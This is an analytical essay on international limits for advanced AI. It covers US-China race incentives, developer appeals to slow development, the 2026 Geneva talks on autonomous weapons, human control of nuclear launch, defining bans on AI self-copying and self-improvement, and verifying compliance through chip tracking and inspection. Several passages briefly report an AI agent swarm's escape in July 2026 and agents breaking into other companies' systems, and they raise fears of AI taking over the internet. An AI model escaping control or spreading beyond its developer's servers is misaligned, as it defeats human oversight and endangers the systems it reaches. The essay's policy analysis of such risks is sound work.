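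Baker and colleagues had suggested that a serious scare could bring rivals together quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. The 2026 incidents were far smaller, and the United States and China responded with nothing broader than their arrangement on AI incidents. The UN's Scientific Panel published an account of the July escape, summarised by the Center on International Cooperation. An account that both rivals accepted could help create the shared understanding that the RAND model requires, but the United States had opposed the panel.

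### The gap with China and the value of a lead

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased systems, so outsiders cannot measure the real gap. In a paper about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. *Compute Access Emerges As The Decisive Bottleneck In US-China Frontier AI Competition* (2026), a summary of that paper, says that tighter controls on chips could turn today's narrow gap between models into an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for those controls, so it has a stake in the forecast.

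A narrow gap makes restraint harder, since either state might win by speeding up, and it makes each suspicious of the other's methods. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November.

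The dispute damages trust, because American officials who believe that Chinese companies evade restrictions on an industrial scale will doubt that China would make those companies obey a treaty. But it also weakens the usual argument against American restraint. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. If that is right, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, and slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors, in which case the effect would be smaller.

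China has its own reasons for mistrust. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the United States came to pursue advanced AI while also trying to slow China down, starting with sweeping export controls in October 2022. China could see an American proposal for mutual restraint, made while the United States is already restraining it, as a request to stay behind.

The value of a lead is also disputed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei mostly asserts this danger rather than demonstrating it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would matter so much less. In the illustration, if racing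 alone were worth 3.2 instead of 4, a state would no longer want to cheat a restrained rival once *d* passed 0.2 instead of 1.

More frightening AI will not automatically make states more willing to stop, however, because the payoff for racing alone could grow along with the danger. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is fast. If the payoff for racing alone rose from 4 to 6, *d* would have to reach 3 before the temptation to race alone disappeared.

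### What developers have asked for

Some of the people closest to frontier AI want a way to slow it down. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supported a pause if leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* called such a pause an extremely complex form of arms control.

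Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

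In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and asked for the slowdown itself. The July escape was one of his reasons, because he feared that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and speed limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, none of them Chinese companies, endorsed the call within a day, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already dissented, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

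In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. The plan includes a 60-to-90-day wait before a new model is used to help build the next one, and possibly a government power to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

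David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. In September, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) had reported his more pointed objection that companies wanting to slow down do not need the government's permission.

In the race model, a company in a trust dilemma would stop if its rivals did, but not alone. Anthropic argued in June, as Dawn reported, that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in front. Amodei also says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. But a company can make safety commitments without giving up much of its lead, as Anthropic did with its evaluators, and Sacks is right that these don't require a law.

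The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf, who favours regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leading company may gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. However, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection would be unlikely to want either.

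The appeals are fairly good evidence that developers see a serious shared danger, since warning that your own product may escape control is unlikely to help sell it. They are weaker evidence that anyone would give up a lead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's position, so his support does not show whether he would accept such a loss. The appeals have also done little to persuade lawmakers and officials in Washington, who had come to see AI leaders as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

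### Limits on a use and limits on capability

States have much more reason to accept some limits than others. A government gives up very little by agreeing not to let AI launch nuclear weapons or help terrorists make a plague. Suppose a state gains only 0.1 by breaking such a ban, and its rival loses nothing except the shared harm. Each state is then better off showing restraint, whatever the other does, if *d* exceeds 0.1. Even governments that think AI is mostly safe could accept a ban like that.

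Other use limits are harder for states to accept. A scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that develops them while its rival holds back gains a decisive advantage in the air. Whether states accept a limit depends more on the military value of what they give up than on whether the rule covers a use or a behaviour. A ban on AI that copies itself without permission is a behaviour red line, but it would be easier to accept because few governments would want such a system.

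A limit on capability is different because it restricts the thing that states are competing for. If AI that improves itself is both the most dangerous kind and the quickest way to get ahead, a ban on developing it would require each state to give up its best chance of winning. Even Amodei's modest delay of 60 to 90 days, though a small part of a 12- to 24-month lead, could use up a large part of a lead of only a few months. American officials would accept the delay only if they believed that Chinese laboratories were waiting too, or that avoiding the danger mattered more than keeping the lead.

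## Whether a prohibition can be defined precisely enough

Two governments that wanted a ban would still have to agree on its wording. If they read the words differently, each may conclude that the other is cheating, and lawyers on both sides will argue that the ban allows whatever their armed forces or companies already do.

A workable prohibition has to describe an act, such as building, deploying or using something, and set a threshold if the act is a matter of degree. It must also specify who is responsible, so that each state knows whom it has to control. States must agree on exceptions in advance. Even a rule that applies under any circumstances can have exceptions, because they define the limits of the forbidden act. For example, a ban on AI that copies itself would probably have to allow researchers to test for that ability on isolated computers.

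One of the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit deploying and using weapons to kill people "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability". A state could still develop and stockpile such weapons, because the prohibition covers only deployment and use. How much human control is required depends on the word "meaningful". The prohibition also requires accountability without specifying whether the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable. It covers only weapons used to kill people, which seems to exempt one that shoots down missiles, but it is unclear whether it covers one that destroys a tank with a crew inside. Negotiators had already been working on these details for more than a decade.

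### Autonomous weapons

States have held these talks mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that limits particular weapons through separate protocols. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision.

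The experts had a real problem defining autonomous weapons. Many warships carry guns that can automatically detect and fire at an incoming missile, because a sailor would react too slowly. The American Phalanx gun has done this since about 1980. A definition covering every weapon that can select and attack a target without further human action would include these guns, and few navies would give them up.

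A very narrow definition has the opposite fault of banning too little. In a 2018 paper for the talks, China listed five basic features of the weapons it had in mind: they would be lethal, operate with no human intervention at any stage, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do things that people did not expect. The law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and no general would want a weapon that nobody could switch off. A ban limited to weapons with all five features would therefore require China, or anyone else, to give up almost nothing.

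Many states and campaigners tried to avoid this choice by focusing on the human role. The British group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase could mean that a person approves each target, or that a commander sets the type of target, the area and the time, and the weapon selects and attacks targets within those limits. On the loosest reading, it might be enough that engineers tested the weapon thoroughly beforehand.

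The United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase in its own military directive. A reasonable argument for this is that a person with two seconds to press a button has some control but hardly any chance to think, whereas a commander who decides in advance where to switch on a missile defence system can exercise a good deal of judgment. However, "appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful", and it lets each army decide what is appropriate. By late 2024 the experts' working text combined the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user, a description most delegations could work with.

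Meanwhile the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted on the subject every year. The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The 2025 text encouraged the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
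| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Turkey abstained in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In the autumn of 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of the next resolution.

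These majorities overstate support for a treaty, because a government can vote for more talks without wanting a ban. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### What happened in Geneva in 2026

In 2023, Guterres first set a 2026 target for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats used the final day of the experts' September session, the last before the review conference, to delete several safeguards from the draft. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) summarises the deleted passages, which required weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, users to consider ethics, and people to review AI-chosen targets before an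 attack. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

At the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. In a video message, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

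*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold works for a group that supports a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night of Friday 20 November. The "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, and then just an "instrument".

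At about 2 a.m., the text still said that states would "negotiate" and that the result would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and to decide afterwards whether it would be binding.

Guterres's target therefore could not be met. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*,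 2026).

### How much of the delay was about definition

The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons explains part of the early delay. In 2014 states had little shared vocabulary for autonomy, and a hasty ban could well have covered missile defences or missed the weapons that worried people most. Even supporters of a treaty disagreed about its scope. The Red Cross responded in 2021 by proposing to ban only two classes of autonomous weapon, those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people, and to regulate the rest.

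The lack of an agreed definition explains much less of the outcome in 2026. Russia had told the Security Council a year earlier that the expert bodies had not yet agreed on basic terminology. But in Geneva it objected to the word "negotiate", even though states settle terminology by negotiating. States can decide whether to start talks on autonomous weapons without first having a better definition of them.

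The American record points to the same conclusion. The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons but opposed the 2025 one, although the weapons had not become harder to define. It made the same switch on a broader resolution about military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the reason it gave for that vote, which was the risk of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Clearer wording would not resolve this objection, because it is to international authority.

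The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in 2023, contained provisions similar to some of those the American diplomats helped to delete, so American officials evidently understood such provisions well enough to apply them to their own forces. A defender of the United States could answer that the Pentagon interprets its own directive and can waive parts of it in an emergency, while other governments would interpret a treaty and accuse American commanders of breaking it. That is a fair reason to tighten the wording in a treaty, but a poor one for deleting it. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026.

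Russia and the United States also gave reasons unrelated to vagueness. According to JURIST, Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents. All three have strong military reasons to stay free to develop these weapons. For years the unsettled definition gave them a respectable excuse, and under the consensus rule they did not need to persuade anyone.

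### Authority to launch nuclear weapons

A ban on AI launch authority is much easier to define. The act is an order to use a nuclear weapon, which a person either gives or does not. The ban has no obvious need for a numerical threshold, and the responsible parties are the nine governments that have the weapons. States also don't have to agree on many exceptions, since none of the nine publicly asks for the right to let a machine start a nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have all affirmed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. China and the United States did so in their joint 2024 statement.

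The difficulty is AI's role before the order is given. AI could interpret satellite data, warn of incoming missiles, predict an enemy's next move, choose targets and recommend a response. The European Leadership Network (2025) writes that the same five states are considering AI for functions that might "directly or indirectly affect nuclear decision-making". A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only evidence is an AI system's warning, still gives the order, but it is less clear whether the president controls the decision in any useful sense.

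A ban on giving AI systems launch authority would still let them judge whether an attack is under way. In September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so a government could replace an officer in his position with an AI system and fully comply with the ban.

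More AI in warning systems could also make mistakes harder to catch. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a paper by Mennesson and Harjani from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that there is little data from nuclear crises for training or testing such a system, so one that does well in simulations may fail in a real emergency. An enemy could tamper with the training data, and perhaps no one would notice until a crisis. Officers under pressure may trust a system's recommendation too readily because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. But AI might also prevent a false alarm by analyzing sensor data better, so a ban on all AI in warning systems could make war more likely.

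Even the term "AI" is hard to define for a ban. RSIS uses it for systems trained on large amounts of data, not those that follow rules written in advance. Under that definition, a ban would not cover a simple automatic trigger that launched missiles whenever enough sensors detected explosions. Requiring a human decision regardless of the technology would be safer and would spare negotiators from having to define AI.

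The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems on 1 December 2025. The non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including those that contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

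The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against.

The nuclear powers did not say they wanted to let AI launch weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained in their *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits, and repeated their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. Russia considered it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, and Pakistan said the text left out other risks from combining AI with nuclear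 weapons, according to RSIS.

The three Western governments' own formula is in one respect wider than the American-Chinese one, which mentions only the decision to use the weapons. Theirs also covers actions "critical" to "informing" that decision, which seems to include the use of early-warning systems. But the three governments would judge for themselves which actions are "critical", and neither their formula nor the resolution defines human control.

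The vote suggests that agreement on a principle does not easily become agreement on a text. However, it did not test the narrow ban alone, because the resolution also covered the whole system of command and communications, where nuclear powers want to use AI. They might accept a single sentence requiring a human to make every launch decision. That sentence would be clear and worth having, and it would not cover warning systems.

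### AI that copies or improves itself

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They also applied this limit to creating new systems with similar or greater abilities, so it covers a model that writes the training code for its successor, even though that model has not, strictly speaking, changed itself.

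AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Suppose a company's staff choose the goals, its AI agents write and test the code for the next model, and its managers approve the training run. On the most natural reading, the company has not crossed the line, because people authorised the work. The Beijing wording is somewhat stricter because it requires human assistance as well as approval, so a company that only approved its agents' work might violate it.

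The rule's effect depends on what counts as "authorisation". If a manager can authorise months of automated research with one signature, the rule covers only systems that act against or beyond their instructions, and a company could hand its entire research programme to AI without breaking it. If a qualified person has to understand and approve each significant change, the rule would prohibit much current practice, because agents can produce code faster than people can read it. If the authorisation must come from a government, the rule is a licensing system, which American officials would oppose, as they usually do.

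Much ordinary work also improves AI slightly. A model may fix a bug in the software that loads training data, suggest a better chip layout or write practice problems for another model. Banning all such work would stop the industry, while limiting the ban to "significant" improvement would require a threshold.

Self-copying is easier to define, but here too the obvious wording fails, because it would cover ordinary practices that nobody means to ban. When more customers use a chatbot, the company's software automatically starts more copies of the model, and no employee approves each one. AI agents also routinely start other agents that run on the same model. The dangerous act is a transfer to computers outside the developer's control, where the developer cannot shut the copy down.

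Permission from just any human cannot be enough either, because a criminal who tells a model to spread across the internet has authorised it in the everyday sense. The permission would have to come from someone entitled to give it, such as the owner of the computers that receive the copy. This rule works fairly well for models that a company keeps on its own servers, but less well for open models, which anyone may download, change and run on rented machines. It is then unclear whether the original developer, the person who changed the model or the company that rented out the machines would be responsible for an escaped copy.

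The text must also specify whether it bans a system from copying itself or bans the ability to do so. A ban on the act takes effect only after a copy has escaped. Banning the ability is more useful but could cover any agent that can operate a computer, since copying files is not difficult. A better rule would restrict access by requiring developers to keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where the model cannot reach or send them. Inspectors could check compliance more easily than they could check a claim about what the model might do in other circumstances. The rule would not cover every escape, however, because agents can break into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, while the model that directs them stays on its developer's servers.

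### Company thresholds as legal definitions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already tried to define how much AI self-improvement is too much, each setting thresholds in the safety policies they published in 2025.

| Company | Automation of research staff's work | Acceleration of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": a superhuman research agent | "Critical": a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
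| Anthropic | AI does all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | About two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, in one year |
| Google DeepMind | AI does all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a competitive cost | Progress well above the rate of 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast |

The three companies evidently worry about the same thing, and the table could give negotiators a useful starting point. But none of these thresholds could serve as a common legal standard as written. Most of the automation thresholds refer to the company's own staff. A Chinese regulator cannot easily tell what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does, and Anthropic could change the job. The acceleration figures also differ considerably. A company whose progress had tripled in speed would be past Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's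 example but well short of OpenAI's threshold.

A threshold based on acceleration also comes too late for a prohibition, which is supposed to prevent self-improvement rather than detect it afterward. If progress must stay five times faster for several months before a company crosses the threshold, the company will already have produced several generations of more capable models. Anthropic's version partly addresses this by counting projected progress as well as past progress, but a company and a regulator can more easily dispute a projection.

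These policies also mostly use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, rather than to define what is unlawful. A company can accept a vague threshold if crossing it leads to better security and another round of tests, but it would contest the wording if crossing it could lead to a criminal charge or an accusation against its government.

Negotiators could replace the references to company staff with a shared set of research tasks and a pass mark. An outside body would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them often, because developers might train models to pass or deliberately fail. A simpler choice is to measure the compute used in training. The EU's AI Act already does this, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is the same in every country, but it measures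 compute rather than ability, and as methods improve, developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute. The EU's figure does not have to be exactly right, because it is used to impose extra duties and a company can argue that its model is an exception. Its accuracy would matter much more in a ban.

Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days avoids some of these problems because checking how much time has passed is easier than testing a model's capabilities. The law would still have to define which new models trigger the wait and what counts as using one of them to build the next.

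### Beginning with a clear core

Supporters of red lines can reply that treaties rarely define everything at the start. States can prohibit the clearest cases, set up a way to revise the text and add detail as they learn more. The CCW, for example, began as a general framework with three protocols, and states later added others, including one on blinding lasers. The chemical weapons ban combines a broad prohibition with lists of particular chemicals that its parties can amend. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's proposal to let a technical body set AI thresholds follows the same reasoning.

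This is a good answer to the demand for a perfect definition, which hardly any law could meet. Courts and officials apply words such as "reasonable" every day. It also shifts attention from the doubtful cases to the clear ones. States do not have to decide how much AI a warning system may contain before they ban automatic launch, or settle the status of a ship's gun before they ban weapons that hunt people with no human deciding whom to attack.

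But the method for adding detail matters as much as the core prohibition. If every addition needs consensus, one state can block any change to the treaty's original text. The CCW's parties face roughly this risk with autonomous weapons. If a majority or a technical body can add prohibitions, the sovereignty objection applies again, unless each state may opt out of additions.

The core must also forbid something that somebody might otherwise do. China's five features define a very clear core, but it covers almost nothing. A ban on automatic nuclear launch meets this requirement better, because a government that feared a surprise attack might one day be tempted by it. So does a ban on letting a model send its weights to outside computers, because it would force careless developers to improve their security.

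Self-improvement fits this approach least well. It ranges continuously from an AI fixing a bug to an AI designing its own successor, and the leading laboratories are already somewhere in that range. States could agree to forbid the extreme case, in which AI carries out the whole process and no human can follow or stop it. But a company approaching that point would probably still have a manager who signed the approvals, so its government could say in good faith that the work was authorised.

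## Whether compliance could be verified

A government that would accept a limit if its rival accepted one still needs a way to know what the rival is doing. The more dangerous it thinks the race is, the less sure it has to be. In the simple race model, each state that races does expected harm *d* to both states. A state that puts *d* between 1 and 2 should hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival is holding back is above 2 − *d*. At *d* = 1.5 the threshold is 50%, and good spies might be enough. At *d* = 1.1 it is 90%, and the government would probably want inspectors too.

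Inspecting AI is harder than inspecting missiles, partly because a trained model is a set of files that a technician can copy and carry out of the building. Finding the chips doesn't show what they are used for, since the same chips can train a model, run a chatbot or forecast the weather. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that training a model and running one both come down to basic arithmetic. Inspection can also expose secrets, because the code and weights that would prove a laboratory's compliance are what a rival would most like to steal.

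### The two main studies

Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI. They reviewed earlier research, talked to experts and estimated how long each verification method would take to develop. Their report circulated widely in 2025, but its estimates date from November 2024.

In a 2025 RAND study, Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from nuclear inspections, collected more than 20 verification methods and looked for ways to defeat each one. They also interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as hardware, computer security and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions or answer narrow technical questions. The interviews were meant to check the findings, not to survey whether experts expect verification to work.

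Both studies assume that the cheat is a government with a great deal of money, and that it has agreed to let inspectors in. Under the RAND scheme, companies first declare their large groups of chips and what they used them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- the declared work happened as described
- that work followed the rules
- the declared chips did no other large job
- no large group of chips is missing from the declaration

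A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so even excellent monitoring of known data centres does little to prevent cheating if the state can hide another one. The verification scheme relies on counting chips because the alternatives are worse. Electricity has too many other uses to be a reliable sign of AI activity, and algorithms are easy to hide because they take up almost no storage space.

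The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates for some of the main methods.

| Method | What it can detect | Time needed, as of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | Registered chips that have gone missing | Under 1 year |
| Location by response time | Chips in the wrong part of the world | 2 to 4 years |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Attempts to join the groups for a large training run | Under 1 year |
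| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden work on any chip that has one | 2 to 5 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | False accounts of how a company trained a model | 1 to 5 years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Almost any violation that staff know about | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | New data centres and power supplies | Under 1 year |

### Finding and counting the chips

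Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through every sale until its owner destroys it. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres. A building full of AI chips looks much like any other data centre, and developers are getting better at making several small sites work as one. The scheme is weakest for the millions of chips already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally. A state could leave some of them out of its first declaration, and spot checks on registered chips would never reveal them.

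Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The reply carries a digital signature, made with a secret key stored in the chip, to show which chip sent it. Anyone who extracted the key could use it to reply from another machine placed near the server. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could protect their keys from a determined government.

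*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still lists this technique as novel, meaning that officials could build it from existing technology but were not yet using it to police exports. The survey suggests testing such methods on export controls before a treaty depends on them. That would be useful practice, though China already objects to those controls.

Inspectors can match the chips in a declared data centre against the register, install cameras and watch the doors to detect anyone adding or removing equipment. This needs little new technology, but governments would have to admit foreign inspectors, and counting chips does not reveal what they are computing. Cloud companies could report what their customers do, much as banks report suspicious payments, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a laboratory with its own chips has no cloud company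 to report on it.

A state might also build a data centre underground or under water to avoid detection. Baker and colleagues argue that even this would risk exposure, because few companies have built data centres under water and their employees could reveal the project.

Physical inspection can rule out large training runs without anyone reading code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to it, called gradients, while chips that serve a chatbot mostly send out text. A data centre could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Each group could still run a chatbot, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

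Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if states need verification soon. However, it would hamper legitimate services that handle images or video. It could also stop working if developers learned to train models over slow connections, and they are making progress.

### Checking what the chips compute

Some AI chips already have security features that could produce a reliable record of what they run. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software could log every job and sign the log so that a company could not delete an entry unnoticed. Confidential computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data, so an inspector could learn whether a model passed a test without seeing its weights or showing the company the questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

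These features would give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips that the other country's companies had designed or made.

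Chips could even be built to need a licence, which inspectors would renew only while the owner complied. This would enforce the rules as well as verify compliance, and whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's AI. That is close to the central control that Michael Kratsios warned the Security Council about. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which each state licenses its own chips, and inspectors can see the licences but not refuse them.

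Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine the design and fit the devices to existing chips. A network tap records a sample of the data passing between chips, and a power meter shows how heavily the chips are being used. Scher and Thiergart also describe sealing a small secure processor in a box with the AI chip. The processor monitors or restricts the chip's work, and tampering with the box destroys the chip.

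Inspectors using network taps and power meters still have to infer what a chip is doing from the outside. Power readings leave large margins of error, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of the networking hardware before inspectors could tap all the traffic between chips. Full coverage could require millions of devices.

Researchers made some progress on verification in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presents a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without first building a processor that both sides trust. Such a processor is hard to build when each side suspects the other of planting hidden functions. Inspectors would still have to work out from the recordings whether a company had followed the rules, and the method does not address hidden chips.

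Inspectors could check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The company would supply its code, its data and copies of the model saved at different points in training, under conditions meant to prevent leaks. Inspectors would choose stretches of training at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. They would then add up the work they had confirmed and compare it with what the company's chips could have done in that time. The company would pass if too little capacity was left for a forbidden run.

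A company might defeat this check by inventing records that pass the spot checks, and researchers do not yet have a complete defence against that. The final sum is also imprecise. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A dishonest company could claim its chips had repeated calculations when they had been doing something else.

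### Staff and spies

Large AI projects involve many people, and any of them might reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A treaty could protect whistleblowers with offers of asylum and give staff regular private meetings with inspectors. It could also let employees see part of what their employer had declared to inspectors, so that they could recognize false statements. Interviews might also expose a violation if employees who were trying to hide it contradicted themselves.

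These methods are cheap and need almost no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose a small, loyal team and watched it closely. Automation also weakens them, because a secret project needs fewer engineers than it did when the two studies appeared, though people would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without another state's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages, informants and hacking. Satellite images can show new buildings and power lines, but probably not whether the computers inside run AI. An agency may also be unable to share evidence with other governments without revealing how it got that evidence.

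Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence by using several methods that back each other up. They expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, so verification at short notice would have to rely on staff and spies. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about acting soon, because access can replace technology. For example, inspectors do not need a tamper-proof chip if a laboratory lets them read its code.

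Whether compliance could be verified depends on how much access governments would give, which the technical research mostly leaves open. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, classifies ways to verify and enforce AI agreements but does not cover legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

### How few chips a violation might need

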